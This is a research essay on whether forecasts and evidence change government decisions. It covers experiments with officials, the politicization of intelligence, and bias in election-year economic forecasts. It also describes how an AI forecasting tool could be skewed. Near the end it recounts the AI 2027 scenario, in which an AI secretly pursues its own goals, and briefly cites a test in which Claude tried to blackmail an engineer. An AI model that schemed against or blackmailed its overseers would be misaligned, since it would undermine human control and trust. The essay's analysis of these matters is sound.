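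Forecasts about AI often aren't tied to a pending decision. A minister who reads that there is a 10% chance of a major AI-enabled cyberattack next year usually has no vote scheduled and no agreed response. A government could set both in advance by requiring, for example, that the minister publish a plan within 60 days if an independent panel put the risk above 10%. That would copy the most effective part of the budget system, along with its weaknesses. People would argue over whether the risk was 9% or 11%, though no forecaster has a track record that justifies such a fine distinction, and a minister who disliked the result could raise the threshold.

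## Do officials change course when shown better evidence?

The British and Czech cases can't show what officials would have done without a forecast. To measure the effect of information, researchers can give it to some officials at random and compare their later choices with those of officials who didn't receive it. Most existing experiments concern social programmes or military scenarios, and many measure only what officials say they would do.

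### Brazil's mayors

The best evidence that information can change policy comes from a 2016 convention for Brazilian mayors. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors to invite to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The presenter described trials in which such letters had increased tax payments, with a main estimate of 12%. She also showed the mayors a sample letter and gave them a printed summary.

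About 38% of the invited mayors attended the session. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities and reached someone in 81% of them. About 32% of municipalities whose mayors weren't invited used reminders. Attending the session raised the share using reminders by 10.3 percentage points.

Hjort and colleagues compared all the mayors they had invited with all those they hadn't. Comparing attendees with other mayors would have been misleading, because those who chose to attend were younger and better educated. The invitation raised adoption by roughly 4 percentage points. If it affected only the 38% who attended, it raised their adoption by about 10 points. That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about zero to 21 points.

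The mayors who attended, and their tax staff, later estimated the letters' effect more accurately, which suggests that the research itself had some influence. But Hjort and colleagues can't rule out that a plain recommendation would have worked just as well.

A separate experiment with 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, tested how research changes beliefs. The officials estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores, and then many of them saw the result of one randomly chosen study. On average they moved about a third of the way from their own estimate to the study's, although about a quarter didn't move at all. The officials also valued research enough to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 to see a result.

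Reminder letters were an unusually easy policy to adopt. They are cheap, mayors wanted the revenue, and few people object to them.

### Cities that didn't use their own results

US cities often failed to adopt letters they had tested themselves. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023) followed up 73 trials that 30 cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments improve their communications. In each trial, a city randomly assigned residents to receive different versions of a letter or email, or nothing. One city, for example, tested a simpler notice about unpaid traffic fines. City staff helped design the new versions and received a short report on the results, but the cities adopted a new version after only 27% of the trials.

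| Type of trial | Share in which the city adopted the new version |
|---|---|
| New version did worse than the alternative | 25% |
| New version did better, but perhaps by chance | 25% |
| New version did better by a statistically significant margin | 30% |
| City already sent a similar communication | 67% (14 of 21) |
| City created the communication for the trial | 12% (6 of 52) |

Cities were almost as likely to adopt a version of a communication that had done worse as one that had clearly done better. Adoption rose from 17% for the third of versions with the smallest effects to 38% for the third with the largest, but that difference could be due to chance. Whether the city already sent a similar communication mattered far more. Adoption was 55 percentage points higher when it did, while academics and staff of similar government teams had predicted a gap of 11 points.

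Nobody randomly assigned cities to test an existing letter or a new one, so something else could explain the gap. But DellaVigna and colleagues found the same gap between trials within the same city, so it doesn't simply reflect some cities being better run. The gap was also similar for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send. The researchers think the main cause is organisational routine. If a city already sends a letter, someone has the job of sending it and only has to change the wording. If the letter is new, someone has to take on the task of sending it. Cities that didn't adopt a new letter after a trial usually sent nothing.

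DellaVigna and colleagues also asked city employees what would help them adopt successful letters. Employees said that having their leaders make it a priority would help most, more than money, staff or training. They rated stronger evidence among the least helpful changes. By failing to adopt the letters that worked, the cities got only about a third of the available improvement.

Developers of AI tools could make forecasts part of a ministry's routine by adding them to documents it already has to produce, such as the impact assessment for a new law. A separate AI briefing would continue after the pilot only if somebody kept sending it.

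### Which evidence officials notice

A leader who can't tell strong evidence from weak may follow the wrong advice. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) showed 1,713 US local officials pairs of invented programme evaluations, randomly varying 15 features of each, and asked which, if any, the officials would recommend.

| Change in the evaluation | Change in the chance of a recommendation |
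|---|---|
| Large effect instead of no effect | +28 points |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable politics | +8.9 points |
| Low instead of high cost | +5.7 points |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | +3.2 points |
| Randomised experiment instead of focus groups | +2.2 points, possibly chance |

Officials trusted large effects from focus groups about as much as large effects from randomised experiments, even though focus groups can't reliably measure a programme's effect. They also rated otherwise identical research as more sound when the effect was large. If ministers reason in the same way, an AI tool that exaggerates what a policy will achieve could be more persuasive than an accurate one. But the sample is a weak guide to ministers, because only 0.7% of the officials contacted responded, and only 2.5% of respondents were elected.

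Another experiment found that elected officials do respond to the quality of evidence. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes how researchers randomly gave 232 US mayors, councillors and other local politicians strong or weak evidence on disputed policies such as rent control and stand-your-ground self-defence laws. Strong evidence from several large studies raised their support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence, such as a local news story about one small programme, had almost no effect.

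The two experiments may have produced different results because they presented the evidence differently. Spohn and colleagues put the research method in one row of a long table, while the politicians read a message built around either strong or weak evidence. Officials may notice quality when someone explains it but miss it in a list of facts. The politicians' opinions moved even on divisive subjects, but the researchers didn't test whether anyone later voted differently.

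Officials may also give too much weight to uncertain findings. Under the standard rule for combining two uncertain estimates, an official should give a study this much weight:

Weight on the study = variance of own estimate ÷ (variance of own estimate + variance of the study)

Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 3 points and a study finds 5. If the two estimates are equally uncertain, the official should give the study a weight of one half and now expect 4. If the study's variance, a measure of its uncertainty, is three times that of the official's estimate, the study's weight is a quarter and the official should expect 3.5.

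*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) compared this rule with the answers of about 400 people at the World Bank, the Inter-American Development Bank and their workshops. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff who design and run aid programmes. Participants said what they expected from a programme and then saw invented results. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied whether one of the results was much better or much worse than each person expected, and how uncertain the results were.

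People changed their expectations more after good news than after bad news, and they paid too little attention to uncertainty. Together, these biases could lead them to expect effects almost 10% larger than the rule implies, with a range of likely values 31% too narrow. Policymakers began with higher expectations than researchers and were more certain of them, despite knowing less about the programmes. But the two biases did not differ significantly between the groups.

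Hjort and colleagues found no preference for good news among Brazilian officials, so this bias may not be general. If it applies to AI, a minister who wants rapid AI growth might accept a low estimate of risk too easily. Vivalt and Coville also found that people responded better to uncertainty when they saw a study's sample size instead of a margin of error.

### Tools that make the evidence easier to use

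A tool can change how officials judge a programme even without giving them new information. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) asked US federal employees for the most they would spend on each of six invented programmes. The researchers randomly varied how many people a programme reached, how long the benefits lasted, and whether it affected the final goal or only a step towards it. The sample was 192 employees from 22 agencies, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*.

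When a programme's impact doubled, employees would spend only about 26% more. The increase was about 51% when they saw two similar programmes side by side. It was about 44% when they had a calculator that converted the total cost into a yearly cost per person, although they could have worked out that figure themselves.

Officials who respond weakly to a programme's impact aren't necessarily making a mistake, because they may value the programme for other reasons, such as its political appeal. But if the employees had only been expressing their preferences, a calculator should have made little difference. They probably had some trouble with the arithmetic, which AI tools could easily do. The experiment doesn't show that the employees' choices improved, since the programmes were invented and no money was at stake. The tools tested also made people more certain of their answers, which would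 be harmful if a tool left out something important.

Officials also have to open the tool. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2020) invited 2,346 US legislators to use an online dashboard showing their constituents' views on policy. Legislators often misjudge these views, which could affect their re-election. Despite repeated efforts to reach them, only 11% opened the dashboard in the first experiment and 2.3% in the second. Those who did were no better at judging their constituents' opinions.

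Kalla and Porter suggest that elected officials may resist facts. Few legislators may also have looked at the information because they were busy or already had pollsters they trusted, but neither reason would explain why those who did look learned nothing. The Brazilian mayors were already at a convention, where an organisation they knew offered help with a problem they wanted to solve. An AI company that emails ministers a link to its forecasting website would probably get results closer to those from the American legislators.

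### Probabilities in numbers and words

Intelligence agencies often write "likely" instead of "65%", partly because they fear that numbers make a guess look scientific and encourage leaders to take risks. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on 407 military officers and civilian officials in two US military education programmes. Participants read about proposed operations, such as a hostage rescue, with the chances expressed in either words or numbers, chosen at random. They then rated their support for acting and for waiting to learn more, each on a seven-point scale.

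The numbers did not make officials more reckless. In one group of 199, average support for a hostage rescue was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The other group, of 208, read about three kinds of operation. Numbers made almost no difference to their support overall, but lowered it by 0.92 for the version of the hostage rescue that the first group had also read. The effect on support may therefore be limited to certain decisions. More caution isn't always better, since hostages can die because of a delay.

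Friedman and colleagues found that when officials estimated probabilities themselves, those who answered in numbers were more overconfident than those who chose from a list of phrases, especially if they were poor forecasters to begin with.

Friedman later collected more than 60,000 judgements from 1,894 national security officials from over 40 countries for *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). When they said a statement had a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 58% of the time. Those answers would have an average Brier score of about 0.35, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. In a randomised test, two minutes of training significantly reduced the overconfidence. The officials were giving quick answers to a survey, so their considered advice may be better. But a well-calibrated AI forecast could be useful to people this overconfident,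 even if they only learned from it how much they didn't know.

### From tax letters to AI

In the illustrative chain of probabilities at the start, leaders had a 40% chance of using a tool and users had a 20% chance of changing a decision because of it, or 8% for both. In Brazil, 38% of invited mayors attended, and attending changed the policy in about 15% of the municipalities that would not otherwise have used reminders. The comparable figure is therefore about 6%, for a policy that was cheap, well tested and uncontroversial.

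The figure would probably be lower for a law requiring AI companies to get a licence before releasing their most capable models. Companies could lobby against the law, and a minister would need support from colleagues and parliament. The minister would also have only forecasts and arguments about an untried law, while a mayor could rely on several trials of the same kind of letter. But a minister about to make a major decision is likely to pay more attention than a legislator receiving an unexpected email.

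The experiments are a better guide to routine AI policy decisions, such as which safety tests a regulator asks for, what companies must include in an incident report, or which AI products a department buys. Officials make these decisions repeatedly, can often reverse them, and already have forms and procedures that a tool could improve.

None of these experiments gave officials forecasts or AI analysis and then tracked their real decisions. Vivalt said in 2026 that she knew of no randomised trials of forecasting's effect on decisions, but was working on one. A trial on the leaders who matter most for AI would be much harder, because the leading AI companies and the ministers who regulate them make too few major decisions. To reliably detect an effect as large as the one in Brazil, researchers would need about 360 comparable decisions in each group, even if every leader offered the tool used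 it.

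## Does intelligence analysis shape policy or bend to it?

Intelligence agencies have advised leaders for decades, so their history is a good guide to what happens when analysis becomes a regular part of government. Scholars call the analysts producers and the leaders consumers. Producers work out what is happening abroad and what may happen next, and consumers decide what to do. Consumers can ignore the analysis, and they control the producers' budgets and senior appointments.

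Policymakers and analysts also tend to think differently. Rovner's *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (2008) describes policymakers as confident people who want firm predictions, while analysts are used to uncertainty and would rather explain what makes an event more or less likely.

### How close should analysts be to leaders?

Sherman Kent, a historian who had worked in American intelligence during the Second World War, gave the traditional answer in a 1949 book. He wanted analysts to have their own organisation, because a policymaking boss would push them towards conclusions that suited the policy. But according to Davis's *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, Kent thought being too far from policymakers was a greater danger than being too close, and he urged analysts to keep asking for guidance.

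Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had briefly run the CIA's Latin American analysis, reviewed Kent's book harshly. He thought it treated the future as something to predict rather than influence. In his view, a forecast that General de Gaulle would take power in six months was little help to an American leader. Kendall wanted analysts to identify the factors that would decide the matter and explain how the United States could affect them. That is close to a conditional forecast, which requires analysts to consider what their own government might do. Kendall thought Kent's rules would stop them from considering it.

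Kent's approach worked best when leaders had a routine for using analysis. President Eisenhower's National Security Council met on a schedule, and its briefing books regularly included intelligence estimates. President Kennedy decided less formally, so analysis often arrived too late. The CIA also moved from central Washington to the Virginia suburbs in the early 1960s. Davis, who served under Kent, says many analysts came to assume that good independent work would attract attention by itself. Kent grew more wary of contact, and warned that analysts who spent time with policymakers would begin to serve power instead of truth.

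Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis from 1982 to 1986, wanted analysts "down in the trenches with the policymakers" and asked for assessments that spelled out what they meant for US policy. But former intelligence officers accused him of demanding slanted work to please the CIA's director, William Casey, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. His defenders say he was only insisting on better arguments. Rovner points out that outsiders can hardly tell slanting from rigorous editing, since in both cases a manager sends drafts back until they change.

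### Ways to bend analysis

Rovner defines politicization as manipulating intelligence to reflect policy preferences. The crudest form is an order to change a conclusion. Clear cases are rare, partly because exposure would cause a scandal. A leader takes less risk by appointing an intelligence chief who already agrees.

Leaders can put quiet pressure on analysts without giving an order, by making it obvious which answers they will welcome. In 2015 civilian analysts complained that US military officials had reworked the analysts' conclusions to make the war against Islamic State look more successful, as Rovner recounts in *Is Someone Politicizing Intelligence on ISIS?* A Republican task force in Congress later found that the military command's reports had been too positive, while the Pentagon's inspector general found no deliberate falsification. Both findings may be right, which is why quiet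 pressure is hard to prove.

Leaders can also quote only the parts they like, without changing the analysis itself. The United States has 18 intelligence agencies, so one of them has often written something that supports the leader's position. Rovner counts selective quotation as politicization only if the leader is signalling to analysts what to write, and otherwise as neglect, but it misinforms the public in both cases.

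Analysts censor themselves when they avoid a subject or soften a finding because they expect trouble. Nobody has to pressure them at the time, and self-censorship leaves no altered draft for an investigator to find.

Analysts can politicize intelligence too, for example by leaking an assessment to damage a policy they dislike. Leaders who suspect this look for more agreeable answers, which analysts see as manipulation, and each side trusts the other less.

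Analysis can also fail when analysts and policymakers agree too readily. Before the 1973 war, Israel's leaders and military intelligence both believed that Egypt would not attack until it had long-range bombers and Scud missiles. Israel took its first steps towards mobilising only the day before Egypt and Syria attacked.

### When leaders resort to it

Leaders can usually ignore an assessment they dislike, so it is puzzling that any would risk a scandal by interfering with it. Rovner attributes this interference to domestic politics. Intelligence is unusually persuasive because it seems to rest on secrets, so leaders selling a controversial policy want the agencies' visible support. A hedged or divided estimate doesn't help them.

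In Rovner's model, politicization requires two conditions. The leader must have publicly committed to a policy, and a sceptical group at home, such as voters, the legislature or the leader's own party, must have the power to damage the policy or the leader.

Rovner tested this on three pairs of cases. In the first, President Johnson ignored intelligence on Vietnam and later politicized it. In the second, Presidents Nixon and Ford both politicized estimates of the Soviet threat, despite their differences. The third compares the American and British governments before the Iraq war. Rovner found that domestic politics explained these cases better than how closely analysts worked with leaders or how much the agencies depended on those leaders.

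If Rovner is right, Kent's separation gives analysts only limited protection, because it doesn't remove the leader's reason to interfere. But Rovner studied only six cases and had to infer motives from the records of people who had good reason to hide them.

### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In October 2002 the National Intelligence Council issued an estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Senators had asked for it before a vote on war, and the agencies wrote it in about three weeks. It said with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was continuing its banned programmes. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched for them.

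| What the estimate said | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|
| Iraq probably had 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agents | No stockpile, only some old munitions; Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stocks in 1991 |
| Iraq had biological weapons and mobile laboratories to make them | No weapons and no such laboratories |
| Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and could have a bomb within the decade | The programme had ended in 1991 |
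| Iraq had missiles that exceeded UN range limits | Correct, but a suspected hidden force of Scuds did not exist |

The claim about mobile laboratories relied heavily on an Iraqi defector in Germany who had made up his story. Some agencies did express doubts. The State Department's analysts saw no compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and Energy Department experts thought the aluminium tubes that others cited as evidence were probably not meant for one. The public version removed or weakened many of these doubts.

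Paul Pillar, who oversaw US intelligence analysis on the Middle East at the time, argued in 2006 that the administration had decided to go to war first and then used intelligence to justify it. By his account, the administration never asked for a broad assessment of Iraq before invading. The dates fit his argument. Vice-President Dick Cheney declared in August 2002 that there was "no doubt" Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, five weeks before the agencies finished the estimate. In January 2003, assessments that Pillar had started on his own initiative warned of a divided and possibly violent Iraq after the war, but they had little visible effect on the plans.

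The official inquiries asked the narrower question of whether officials had pressured analysts to change their judgements about Iraq's weapons. The Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence of this in 2004, and a presidential commission agreed in 2005. Both blamed weak sources and untested assumptions for the errors. Pillar objected that asking analysts whether anyone had pressured them would reveal only the crudest interference. The commission accepted that analysts had worked in a climate that did not encourage them to question the common view. Even if nobody ordered a false conclusion, Pillar could still be right that the conclusion made no difference to the president's decision.

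Robert Jervis, a political scientist who had advised the CIA, doubted that pressure explained the errors about Iraq's weapons. Governments that opposed the war also believed Iraq had banned weapons, and American analysts resisted strong pressure to link Iraq with al-Qaeda. Nexon replies in *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* that officials resist when they think they can succeed, so resisting on one subject doesn't prove that they resisted on another.

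Rovner also cites the historian John Prados, who found that the wording of CIA estimates of Iraq's weapons became much more ominous after 2001, although the agency had little new information. The attacks of 11 September 2001 might be an innocent explanation, because agencies that had just missed one threat had reason not to understate the next. Analysts also had to guess from Iraq's past behaviour once UN inspectors left, but that happened in 1998, so it doesn't explain why the estimates changed when they did.

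Rovner (2012) blames the flawed estimates on pressure from policymakers. That explanation seems too strong for the basic belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, since governments with opposite aims shared it. Pressure better explains why analysts sounded so certain. In an SMU interview, *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, he says politicization leads analysts to present patchy evidence with unrealistic confidence.

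An accurate estimate might not have changed President Bush's mind, but it might have changed some minds in Congress, which still had to vote. But few members studied the estimate they had. The Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators had read past the summary.

### Does strategic analysis change policy?

The Iraq case fits a broader argument that strategic analysis, which covers major trends and other countries' intentions, seldom changes policy. Stephen Marrin, a former CIA analyst, argues that senior officials already have their own views and sources, so they can treat the agencies' assessments as optional. Jervis thought leaders must show confidence to win support for a policy, but analysts keep giving them reasons for doubt.

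Some presidents hardly read the analysis. Nixon stopped reading his daily intelligence summary. Julia Curlee, a former presidential briefer, told The Steady State, a group critical of President Trump, that Trump doesn't normally read his either. This weakens the earlier suggestion that putting crowd forecasts in the President's Daily Brief would make other offices want them.

The warnings of Russia's invasion of Ukraine are a partial exception. By late October 2021, American agencies had concluded that Russia was preparing a large attack. President Biden sent the CIA's director to Moscow to warn President Putin, shared the intelligence with allies and published some of it. Britain accepted the warning and sent Ukraine about 2,000 anti-tank missiles in January 2022. Western governments also prepared sanctions before Russia invaded on 24 February.

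Other governments heard the same warnings and did much less. French intelligence thought an invasion was unlikely because it would harm Russia too much, and the head of French military intelligence lost his job soon after Russia invaded. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the attack began. Some European officials distrusted American intelligence because of its false 2002 estimate on Iraq, which made its accurate warnings about Ukraine less useful.

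Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, publicly played down the danger and ordered general mobilisation only after the invasion began. He later said that openly preparing people for war would have cost the economy $7 billion a month. That cost might have made even a leader who believed the forecast hesitate to prepare openly.

The warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine mainly prompted action from governments that already distrusted Russia and had options short of fighting. They didn't prevent the invasion. American agencies also wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days, which made sending heavier weapons seem less worthwhile.

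An estimate on Iran had a stronger effect on President George W. Bush, who disliked it. In December 2007 the US agencies published their judgement that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. Critics accused the agencies of meddling in policy and making analytical mistakes. Bush later wrote in his memoir that the estimate had tied his hands, because he could not have explained attacking a country after his own agencies said it had stopped its weapons programme. He could have set aside a secret estimate much more easily, but the public could read this one.

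### Dismissals and cuts in 2025 and 2026

The power of published intelligence also gives leaders a reason to punish the people who write it. In March 2025, Trump invoked a wartime law, the Alien Enemies Act, to deport alleged members of the gang Tren de Aragua without the usual hearings. He justified this by claiming that Venezuela's government directed the gang. In April, a National Intelligence Council assessment concluded that the government probably did not, and a declassified version became public in May.

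About a week later Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, dismissed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. A spokesperson told Defense One that the aim was to end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence (*US spy chief fires intelligence leaders who disputed Trump's Venezuela-gang claims*, 2025). According to AP, Gabbard's office also said the two officials opposed the president, but gave no examples. The New York Times reported on emails in which a senior aide to Gabbard had asked for a rewrite of the assessment so that nobody could use it against Gabbard or the president.

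The case fits Rovner's conditions because Trump had publicly committed himself to the deportations and judges could stop them. Rovner doesn't list courts among his powerful groups, but they meet his definition of one.

In June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" them. A leaked preliminary assessment from the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back only a few months. The administration replied that the agency had low confidence in this estimate, and the CIA's director cited newer intelligence that rebuilding would take years. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the agency's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. Officials said only that Hegseth had lost confidence in Kruse, so it is plausible but unproven that the assessment contributed to his dismissal.

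That month Gabbard also announced that she would cut her own office by more than 40%, calling it bloated and prone to leaks and politicized analysis. She closed the group that wrote *Global Trends*, a series of reports on the world's long-term future. Her office said a draft of the next report broke professional standards and promoted a political agenda at odds with the president's priorities.

By June 2026 the office had shrunk from just over 2,000 people to 1,300, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New acting intel czar Bill Pulte starts trimming staff as Trump urged* (2026). About 20 people had left the National Intelligence Council, including senior officers for Russia, China and Europe. Trump said that many people there, especially holdovers from earlier administrations, did not belong. Senator Tom Cotton, who has proposed a limit of 650 full-time staff, called the return of some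 officers to their home agencies "a step in the right direction". Some critics of Trump's methods agreed that the office was too large, so the cuts alone aren't evidence of politicization.

Some evidence suggests that analysts have become more cautious. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, said they hesitate to write about potentially controversial subjects, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026) quotes a report in The Atlantic about an unpublished CIA survey in which some staff felt pushed towards preferred conclusions. Neither source is strong evidence, though self-censorship rarely leaves better. Himes is a political opponent of the president, and the survey was voluntary, so worried staff may have been more likely to answer. Curlee (2026) argues in *What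 They Want to Hear* that analysts have learned to stay silent because of dismissals and the loss of security clearances.

Intelligence may also be reaching fewer people. *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) cites eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter, who said that sharing with Congress and across the government had slowed and sometimes stopped for a time.

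The administration and its critics accuse each other of politicizing intelligence. The Council on Foreign Relations explains that critics see the administration suppressing professional judgement, while the administration believes it is removing political bias. Outsiders struggle to settle such disputes because most assessments are secret, and many are too vague to score for accuracy.

### Economic forecasts before elections

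Political bias is much easier to measure in economic forecasts, because governments regularly publish them as numbers that can be compared with forecasts from banks and other institutions. *Electoral Cycles in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Cipullo and Reslow, 2022) uses such forecasts to test whether governments in the United States, Britain and Sweden became more optimistic before elections.

Comparing forecasts with actual growth would not be enough, because an unexpected recession makes everyone look too optimistic. Cipullo and Reslow therefore also compared governments with other forecasters, and campaign periods with other times. Suppose a government's growth forecasts are too high by 0.6 percentage points before elections and 0.3 points otherwise, while other forecasters' errors rise from 0.2 to 0.3 points:

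Extra government bias before elections = (0.6 − 0.3) − (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.2 points

The real figures were between 0.1 and 0.3 points, while growth in the three countries averaged about 2%. In the United States, the bias disappeared when the president could not run again. It was smaller when the president's party did not control both houses of Congress, and larger when the election looked close.

This pattern suggests that governments were trying to influence voters. But Cipullo and Reslow can't tell whether officials privately believed the optimistic forecasts or changed them before publication. Governments may also find it hard to stop exaggerating. If voters expect exaggeration and discount for it, an honest government looks worse than it is, like the adviser in the earlier example whose reports the leader always adjusted downwards.

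Britain set up the Office for Budget Responsibility partly to solve this problem. The change reduced the overall forecast error but not the pre-election bias, though that result covers only the three elections held between the office's creation and 2022. In Sweden the finance ministry's forecasts became too optimistic before elections, while those of other public agencies did not, so voters could at least compare the two.

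### How someone could bend an AI tool

The people who choose an AI tool, write its questions and decide who sees its answers have careers to protect, even though the tool does not. They could skew its advice even if the model never gave flattering answers.

Selective use becomes easier when a tool can answer the same question again and again. Suppose a ministry wants to say that the risk from a new AI model is below 5%. Each time staff change the wording or switch to another model, they have a 20% chance of getting such an answer. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one convenient answer in ten is:

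1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89, or 89%

A minister who sees only that answer may not know about the other nine. An automatic log of every question, instruction and answer would reveal them, as long as somebody outside the ministry could read it.

| Form of bending | How it could work with an AI tool | Would a full log reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct order | Staff instruct the tool to assume that safeguards work | Yes |
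| Quiet pressure | A supplier adjusts its product to suit a client it wants to keep | Only by comparison with outcomes or other forecasters |
| Selective use | Staff run many versions and pass on one | Yes |
| Self-censorship | Staff never ask about an awkward risk | No, though a reader might notice the gap |

Intelligence analysts disliked leaving a record of who was wrong, and ministers may dislike it more. A government could classify the AI tool's log, or staff could test their questions on another system first. Rovner's account suggests that they would be most tempted to do this when a minister had already promised a policy and was about to face a hostile vote.

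Logs would also help less with forecasts of the largest AI risks than with forecasts of economic growth. Cipullo and Reslow could measure bias because they had many forecasts, known outcomes and independent forecasters for comparison. For a question like whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century, someone reading the log could see that a ministry asked ten times and published the lowest answer, but not which answer was closest to the truth. Staff who expect outsiders to read the log may stop asking questions whose answers they fear.

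## Have AI scenarios and trend reports changed policy?

Leaders find it harder to ignore an analysis once it is published, as President Bush found with the 2007 estimate on Iran. Since 2023, researchers, companies and governments have published many scenarios of AI's future and measurements of its progress, partly hoping that leaders would act on them. At least one scenario reached the US vice president.

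A leader may have read a work, cited it, agreed with it, or made a different decision because of it. Outsiders can often establish whether the leader read or cited the work. It is harder to show that the work led the leader to agree with it, because the leader may already have held the same view. It is hardest to show that the work changed a decision, because many other things influence what a government decides.

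### What AI 2027 forecast

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published the best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI over safety concerns. His co-authors include Eli Lifland and Scott Alexander, whose article on AI forecasting came up earlier.

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. Its AI systems become good at writing software and, as a side effect, at hacking. In February 2027 China steals one of them. By March OpenBrain has AI that codes better than its best engineers, and the company starts to automate AI research. Progress speeds up, and the company's newest system, Agent-4, secretly pursues goals of its own. Researchers find evidence of this, and a small committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In one ending the committee keeps using it because they fear losing to China, and AI eventually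 wipes out humanity. In the other the company slows down and builds safer systems, which leaves a handful of people with enormous power.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a legal affairs site, that each step was the authors' best guess at what would most likely come next. Even so, the whole story could be too fast. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance of happening and delaying AI. A best-guess story leaves out all three, because each is unlikely. But if they are independent, the chance of at least one is:

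1 − 0.7³ = 0.66, or 66%

That is partly why the authors' median dates, which they thought AI was as likely to beat as to miss, were later than the dates in *AI 2027*. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing.

### What Vice President Vance took from it

Almost a million people visited the scenario's website within weeks. On 21 May 2025 the New York Times released columnist Ross Douthat's interview with JD Vance, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025). Douthat had interviewed Kokotajlo a week earlier, and Vance told him he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on".

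Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and wondered whether Americans would end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." if the United States paused and China did not.

Optimists think Vance took the danger of losing control of AI seriously. Three months earlier, he had told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could cripple the AI industry (Fortune, 2025). A politician with that view might have dismissed a pause, but Vance treated it as an open question.

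Pessimists think he came away from the scenario believing that the US is in a race with China. Much of the plot is about spying and competition between the two countries, and a reader who isn't already worried about AI safety could easily conclude that America has to win. Anyone who thinks a pause would mean falling behind China will probably decide against one.

Deciding between these readings depends on what Vance would have said if he had not read the scenario. He would probably have worried about China anyway, since American politicians had talked about technology in those terms for years. His uncertainty about a pause is more surprising, so it is better evidence of influence. But Douthat raised the subject, and a politician who says "I don't know" may only be avoiding a commitment. The interview shows that Vance read the scenario, but it is weak evidence that he changed his mind and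 doesn't show that he changed a policy.

His later remarks don't settle the question. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he said some AI companies had a "really, really weird spiritual dark energy". That suggests unease, but about something vaguer than an AI system with hidden goals. The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance’s AI Doctrine* (2026) found it unclear how his views might translate into policy.

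Others in Washington have accepted the scenario's central technical claim but concluded that America should go faster. Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, said after a briefing from industry experts that leading companies may soon achieve self-improving AI and that the United States must reach that point. A later section discusses whether this thinking makes the danger worse.

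### Did it reach Congress?

The ideas in AI 2027 came up in Congress. At *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, a June 2025 hearing of the House Select Committee on the CCP, the senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a film clip about a rogue AI army and said he was working on a bill to require advanced AI to follow human values. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told members that America was in two races, one with China for commercial and military advantage and one of "humanity against time". He asked for a classified programme to measure the risk of losing control of AI. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a newsletter post on the hearing, Zvi praised Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, for raising the prospect that AI systems will soon do their own research.

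These ideas had many other sources. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, told the committee that very powerful AI might be possible by late 2026 or early 2027. The dates resemble those in AI 2027, but Anthropic had given the government the same estimate a month before the scenario came out. Krishnamoorthi relied on a film and on a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker. Another member asked about an Anthropic test in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer. The scenario may have made such talk more respectable, but the hearing is not good evidence that it did.

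### The criticism and the changing dates

Some critics attacked the forecast itself. According to the AI Futures Project, the scenario's authors thought reaching superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at everything, would take about a hundred years of research at human speed, and that AI researchers would do that work in about a year. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, objected that a single bottleneck could ruin this. Suppose AI does 95% of the work 250 times faster but the other 5% still goes at human speed:

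95 ÷ 250 + 5 = 5.4 years

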